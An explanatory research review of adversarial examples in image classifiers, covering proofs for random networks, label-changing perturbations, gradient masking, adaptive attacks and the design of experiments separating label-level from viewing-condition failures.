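Small perturbations can reverse the output of a network with random weights. Such a network has not been trained, so the cause cannot be that it learned the wrong difference between labels or saw too few views. The simplest case is a single layer that returns the sign of $w^\top x$, where $w$ is random and $x$ has $n$ components. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w^\top x|/\|w\|$, which is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 1/388 of $\|x\|$.

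Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, describes how researchers extended this result to deep networks. Daniely and Shacham proved it for networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues, and then Bartlett and colleagues, relaxed that condition and showed that one gradient step is enough to find the perturbation. Montanari and Wu removed the width condition.

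Daniely's own proof covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, and it is simpler. It starts from the fact that rotating the input of a randomly weighted network does not change the odds of any answer. We can therefore treat the network as fixed and the input as a random point on a sphere. Suppose also that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, as it does with some common types of unit. Then each answer covers half of the sphere, and in high dimensions almost every point lies close to any region that covers half. For a network that connects every unit to every input, the theorem guarantees that with probability at least $1-2e^{-\tau^2/32}$ a change of

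$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{n-2}}\,\|x\|$$

is enough to reverse the answer, unless the output is exactly zero. To make this 95% certain, $\tau$ has to be about 10.9. The change is then at most 2.8% of the length of a 224 by 224 colour image, or about 20% for a CIFAR-10 image. Another theorem covers the more widely used ReLU units in networks of fixed depth.

The guarantee is much weaker for a convolutional network that takes photographs directly as input. For such networks, the number of values at each position replaces $n$ in the formula, and a colour photograph has only three. The proof was not meant to give the best possible limit, so these networks may be just as fragile, but the theorem does not prove that they are.

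Random networks have adversarial examples, so fragility doesn't require either kind of generalisation failure. This fragility may not survive training, though, because a random network's boundary is placed without regard to the data, and training moves it away from the training images. In directions where the training images never vary, ordinary training may still leave the random weights uncorrected, as in the toy problem with blank inputs. The proofs about random networks could then explain part of the fragility to perturbations that leave the image manifold. Daniely also cites work by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues, who proved that some trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples. How much of the initial fragility survives training must still depend on the data, since Ilyas and colleagues made networks much more robust by changing only the training images.

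## How experiments can separate the two kinds of failure

Researchers can test whether labels or viewing conditions are responsible for adversarial examples by changing one of them in the training set and measuring how easily attacks fool the resulting network. But changing one usually changes other things too. For example, photographs from new angles often show new objects against new backgrounds. Each extra difference is a confound, because it could produce the result by itself.

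### When the correct label changes too

An altered image is an adversarial example only if its correct label is unchanged. The formal definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes this condition and also requires the altered input to belong to the domain the classifier is meant for. If that domain contained only possible photographs, many images produced by pixel attacks would not count as adversarial examples. Most experimenters check neither condition, but keep the perturbation small and assume that the correct label is unchanged.

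That assumption can fail even for handwritten digits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that make people see a different digit. For each digit, their program took the training images with other labels, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the closest match. It then made the original digit look more like that match, within a limit on the size of the change. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label.

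When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a limit of 0.3, which is standard for these digits, 21% and 26% succeeded. Another version of the attack changed about 25 pixels by any amount and succeeded on 55% of digits. The 55% may be slightly too high. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives 48%. Both papers also report that people kept the original label for 34 of the 100 digits and reached no agreement on 18, which leaves 48 successes.

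A good network should change its answer when the digit changes. On the digits that people relabelled under the 0.3 limit, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues never agreed with them. For another network, a mathematical proof guarantees that no change of up to 0.4 can alter its correct answers on 87% of test digits. That network kept the original label for 96% of the automatic alterations, as the proof suggests, but agreed with people on only about 60% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones.

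### Why one size limit cannot fit every image

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to image $x$ that alters its correct label. A network trained to ignore only changes smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ can still err after a larger change that people consider harmless. If it is trained to ignore larger changes too, it must give the old label to some pictures that now show something else. A single limit could avoid both problems only if every harmless change were smaller than every harmful one, which is not the case when size is measured with a pixel norm. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using an $\ell_2$ change of 19, though random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also proved that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a measure one could label a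 new picture by its nearest labelled neighbour.

The trade-off appeared in networks trained against pixel attacks with limits from 0 to 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often the network agreed with people about the altered digits. Even a limit of 0.2 made a network worse than an ordinary one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no existing method improved resistance to label-changing perturbations while preserving resistance to ordinary ones.

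A network can therefore learn the wrong difference between labels without being fragile. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than half the maximum, which helps to predict the digit 8 in MNIST. The digits are almost pure black and white, so changing a pixel by 0.4 cannot move it across the halfway mark. A network that relied on this count would resist the attack even though the count does not define an 8, so the label-level failure would not show up in its attack rate.

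Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, although those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network. Rotating and shifting digits changes the viewing conditions, yet training on them partly corrected a mistake about labels. It is therefore risky to infer the cause of an error only from what reduces it.

When changes to an image can be large, networks can ignore almost everything people see. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an ImageNet network that can run backwards. Its last layer has as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest do not affect the answer. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a picture.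 It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet18, and a gradient search found similar pictures for a conventional ResNet152. Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy training, which encourages a network to use enough evidence to predict the label but not to use all the evidence available.

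Ordinary attacks and label-changing ones can find different errors in the same classifier. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues shows this on the problem of the two concentric spheres, using a classifier that measures a point's length but ignores ten of its 500 coordinates. An attacker can move an outer point along its own sphere, putting more of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier calls it an inner point. An attacker can also lengthen an inner point in the ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere, and the classifier still calls it an inner point. Ordinary attacks fail when they start from inner points and label-changing attacks fail when they start from outer ones, so testing with only one kind would miss the errors that the other finds.

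### Altered photographs that no longer fit their label

The same confound affects robust accuracy on photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8/255, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled those images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their original label, and leaving them out raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

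The count is rough because it relies on only three people, all from the research team. Some of the images may also have been hard to recognise before the attack, although people were 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. If so, counting images that also fool people as network errors would make a robust network look worse than it is compared with a fragile one.

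As a control, experimenters can show people a sample of altered images from every network in the comparison, mixed with unaltered ones, and count only errors on images whose correct label has not changed. For some synthetic tasks, such as the one with curves that cross themselves, a program can check every label. A camera movement can hide the parts that make an object recognisable, so camera attacks need the same check.

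### Backgrounds and objects that come with a label or a view

A pattern in the background can also predict the label. In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) made a small dataset of geometric shapes in which certain blocks of colour tended to appear with particular shapes. They used projected gradient descent to attack a network trained on these images, and the attack mostly altered the blocks. They trained another network to rely on patterns that stay consistent when it samples the image around different centres. To fool that network, the attack had to change the shape.

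The network's reliance on the blocks is a label-level failure. But if the colour came from lighting, the same errors could look like a failure to cope with new light. Researchers can control for this by giving every label the same mix of backgrounds, textures and lighting, as Madan and colleagues did with their rendered objects. Restoring the link between labels and these conditions in a second training set would then show how much that link adds to the attack rate. Photographs allow this only partly, because researchers can break only the links they have thought of. A dataset with a known extra pattern also avoids the circularity, raised by Tang and colleagues, of identifying a feature as non-robust because an attack can change it.

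New objects often appear in new views. If a network trained on some chairs from the front fails on other chairs from above, either the chairs or the angle could be responsible. Alcorn and colleagues' retrained AlexNet, for example, recognised its training objects in most random poses but still failed on new objects. Experimenters can separate the two effects by holding back some objects and some views from training, then testing all four combinations of familiar or new objects with familiar or new views. The effect of the view is the rise in errors when the view changes but the objects stay the same.

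### Accuracy, labels and images

A network that makes more ordinary mistakes will usually have more errors near any starting image, as the calculation for Madan and colleagues' networks showed. Attacking only correctly classified images removes the most obvious form of this confound. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* used 3,000 such images for each network when it compared the paths of attacks. But if each network starts from the images it classifies correctly, a weak network starts from an easier set than a strong one. It is better to use images that every network classifies correctly, and to report how many images this leaves out. The random search suggested as a control for CMA-Search would also be useful here.

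An attack has more ways to succeed when a network has more labels, because a network with ten labels can mislabel an image in nine ways and a network with two can do so in only one. The mistakes also differ in seriousness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may mean little, so their ImageNet attacks had to produce a randomly chosen label. A comparison between networks with different numbers of labels should therefore test them all on a choice between the same labels.

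The number of training images matters too. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks adversarially on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted the resulting loss with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the other symbols are constants for pictures of a given quality. More images lower the loss, but by less and less, until it approaches the floor set by $E$ and the size of the network. Better pictures lower both $B$ and $E$. An experiment that adds views by generating pictures may therefore change the quality of the training set even if it keeps the number of images the same. The number of training steps also has to match, since a network that passes ten times over a larger set gets more updates than one that passes ten times over a smaller set.

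### Comparing a camera movement with a change of pixels

Camera movements are measured in degrees or metres and pixel changes in brightness, so their sizes cannot be compared directly. Converting both to pixel distance does not help. If a camera photographs a fine chequered pattern and moves by one square, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel black. This change has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1, the largest possible, though a person would hardly notice it. Expressing each change as a percentage of its allowed range also fails, because the experimenter chooses the range, so doubling the range of camera positions halves the percentage for the same movement.

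One partial solution is to increase both kinds of change until each lowers people's accuracy by the same small amount, then compare the attacks at those limits. This makes the changes equally harmful to human recognition, which is more relevant to the question than making them numerically equal. Another is to compare each attack with random changes of the same size in the same variables. This comparison needs no common unit and indicates whether errors fill large regions or only narrow ones.

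The safest approach is to compare each attack's success rate before and after a change in training, rather than compare the two attacks with each other. If attacks on a network succeed 70% of the time with camera movements and 90% of the time with pixel changes, the difference depends on the limits chosen for each attack. But if training on more varied views lowers the camera rate from 70% to 40% and leaves the pixel rate at 90%, the limits can't explain the drop, because they were the same before and after. A pixel attack that already succeeds almost every time may hide an improvement, so researchers should repeat it at several smaller limits.

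Talluri (2026) lists testing under a single norm as a common weakness in current work. The paper's open-source testing program, *Auto-ART*, tests several pixel norms as well as spatial and semantic changes, and reports the worst result. That is useful for security, but an experiment about causes needs the result for each kind of change, because the worst result alone does not show which kind the network learned to resist.

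### Attacks that fail because the gradient misleads them

If an attack rarely succeeds, the network may be robust or the attack may be weak. A common reason for a weak attack is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist near an image but the gradient does not lead to them. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to one of four brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent does not move. A slightly larger change can still push pixels to the next level and fool the network.

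Athalye and colleagues described three ways in which defences cause this, and an answer to each:

- A step such as rounding has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the network as usual but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- The network changes its input at random, so each gradient points somewhere different. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in the method that produced the turtle.
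- The computation is so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the search in other variables to avoid the long computation.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hide adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was not among the seven, and its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 remained at 47%.

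They also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. Three are that a single large step works better than many small ones, that an attack without gradients works better than one with them, and that random sampling finds errors the gradient attack missed. The other two are that an attack with no size limit sometimes fails and that a larger limit does not produce more errors. Madan and colleagues may have seen one of these signs when gradient descent struggled to find bad camera positions but trial-and-error search succeeded.

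An attack can be inadequate even when none of the five signs appears. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a counterexample that passed the test even though its apparent robustness came mainly from masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which is better suited to comparing training sets. If finer labels or more varied views made the gradient only slightly less useful, a model tested with a fixed attack would look slightly more robust when it was not.

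### How researchers test robustness now

AutoAttack addresses some of these problems by combining four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool behind RobustBench. But AutoAttack is a minimum, and good practice also includes checking that the attacks have converged and designing an adaptive attack, which targets the particular network's defences.

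*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an adaptive attack can matter. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255, improving their attack step by step.

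| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, designed on a copy that simply averages the layers' answers | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and another loss function | 11.3% |

Cat-like features in a picture made by an attack do not prove that a network is robust. When an attack with no size limit turned a blank picture into a "cat", the result had such features, as it does for networks that really are robust. This was a good reason to trust the defence, but its final accuracy was low. A smooth attack path does not prove robustness either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and gradient directions during the attack. The number of steps before the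 first error distinguished them better.

Researchers can also test an attack before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues used a method by Zimmermann and others that retrains a network's last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The defence's original evaluation found only 60% of these examples, so it was too weak to show that a network had none. An attack can also wrongly count images that were changed too much. A bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' own attack allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, so they now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

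### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ in robustness because they started from different random weights, as Madan and colleagues found with their artificial data. If an experiment compares only one network from each condition, a difference caused by the starting weights could therefore look like an effect of labels or views.

The experimenter has to train several networks for each condition and treat each one as a single observation, because attacking more images only measures the same two networks more precisely. Suppose the attack rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then about ±10 points with three runs and ±3 points with ten. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* used three runs, which is enough to detect only large differences if the runs vary this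 much.

### An illustrative design with matched numbers of images

The following design illustrates how to apply these controls together. Nobody has reported results from it. It uses rendered objects with plain materials and backgrounds, and divides the directions around an object into ten ranges of 36 degrees. A cell is one combination of a label and a range.

| Network | Labels | Viewing ranges | Images per cell | Total images |
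|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| A | 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

All three networks train on chairs and tables from the same two ranges of viewing directions. Network A also trains on eight other kinds of object from those two ranges, and network B also trains on chairs and tables from the eight other ranges. Within each network's training set, every label appears in every range, so the viewing direction gives no clue to the label.

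The test uses new pictures from the four cells that all the networks share. Each network computes a score $z$ for chairs and one for tables, and its answer depends on

$$m(x) = z_{\text{chair}}(x) - z_{\text{table}}(x).$$

A positive $m$ means "chair" and a negative one means "table". Leaving out A's other eight scores gives every network the same two-way choice and avoids summing logits, which can make a network easier to attack. Each attack tries to change the sign of $m$. It uses the scores directly because the gradient can vanish when a network turns very confident scores into probabilities. One attack changes pixels, and the other moves the camera within the shared ranges. Both start from pictures that all the networks classify correctly.

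A and B have the same number of images, but the baseline has a fifth as many. A network trained on fewer cells can match A and B on images per cell or on total images, but not both. A second baseline with 5,000 images in each of the four cells would match their total of 20,000. The table shows invented success rates for the pixel attack and which explanation each pattern would favour.

| Baseline | Larger baseline | A | B | What the pattern would favour |
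|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 50% | 77% | The label-level hypothesis |
| 80% | 78% | 77% | 50% | The viewing-condition hypothesis |
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 55% | The number of images |
| 80% | 78% | 79% | 78% | Neither hypothesis |

If only A improved, learning to separate more labels would have led the network to a safer way of telling chairs from tables. Another test could check whether A had stopped using fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) applied the random image changes used in training to pictern that an attack had already altered. About 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label. About 86% of the examples that did not transfer to other networks went back to the original label, which suggests that they relied less on patterns in the data. If A had stopped using fragile features, examples that keep the attacker's label should become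 rarer. According to the paper, the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, so the test would show a tendency rather than a clean division.

If only B improved, that would mean training on a wider range of views produces a rule that also resists attack better in familiar views. The errors would still not be viewing-condition-level failures in the strict sense, because the attacked views are familiar to every network. The experimenter should also test the networks, without an attack, on chairs and tables seen from above, which none of them trained on. If B did no better there than the baselines, training on extra views would not have helped it handle new ones, and its resistance to pixel attacks would need another explanation.

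Extra labels might help only against the pixel attack, and extra views only against the camera attack. The two weaknesses would then have at least partly separate causes, and each hypothesis would explain one of them.

### What an interaction would mean

Labels and views may also affect each other. Testing this takes a fourth network with all ten labels and all ten ranges. Let $r_0$, $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_{AB}$ be the attack rates of the baseline, A, B and the fourth network. The interaction is

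$$I = r_{AB} - r_A - r_B + r_0,$$

which is zero when the two gains simply add up. Suppose the baseline has an attack rate of 80%, A 60% and B 70%. If the gains added up, the fourth network would have a rate of 50%. A rate of 30% would give $I = -20$ points, meaning that extra labels help more when views are varied. This might happen if the network learns from one label how turning changes an object and applies it to the others. A rate of 60% would give $I = 10$ points, meaning that labels and views partly do the same job, so a network that has one gains less from the other.

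A small interaction would mean little, because its size depends on whether the gains are measured in percentage points or as proportions. Adding the gains in percentage points gives an expected rate of 50%. But A lowers the rate by a quarter and B by an eighth, and applying both reductions in turn gives 52.5%. The number of images also differs between networks. With 1,000 images in each cell, the fourth network needs 100,000, which is 25 times as many as the baseline, while A and B each have five times as many. If every fivefold increase lowered the attack rate by the same number of points, the number of images alone would produce no interaction. With diminishing returns, it could produce a small positive one.

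### Differences that the design leaves in place

A and B train on the same total number of images, but B trains on more images of the attacked labels, with 10,000 chairs to A's 2,000. B may therefore classify chairs better for reasons unrelated to the angle. A version of B with 200 images per cell would train on 2,000 chairs, as A does, but would have only 200 of them in each shared cell.

A trains on more objects than B as well as more labels. If each label has 40 objects, A trains on 400 and B on 80. To separate the effect of labels from the effect of objects, the experimenter could train a copy of A on the same 20,000 pictures, with the ten labels merged into two groups, one containing chairs and the other tables. Any difference between A and its copy would come from the labels, since the pictures are identical. The result could still depend on how the labels were grouped, so the experimenter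 would need to try several groupings.

The choice of labels and ranges also matters. A network would have to learn more about chairs to tell them from stools and benches than to tell them from aeroplanes, and it may learn more from views from behind than from views a few degrees from the familiar ones. Eight labels and eight ranges are equal in number, but there is no common unit for comparing them. If A improved by 20 points and B by 10, these eight labels would have helped more than these eight ranges, but only repeated experiments with other labels and ranges could show whether that holds in general.
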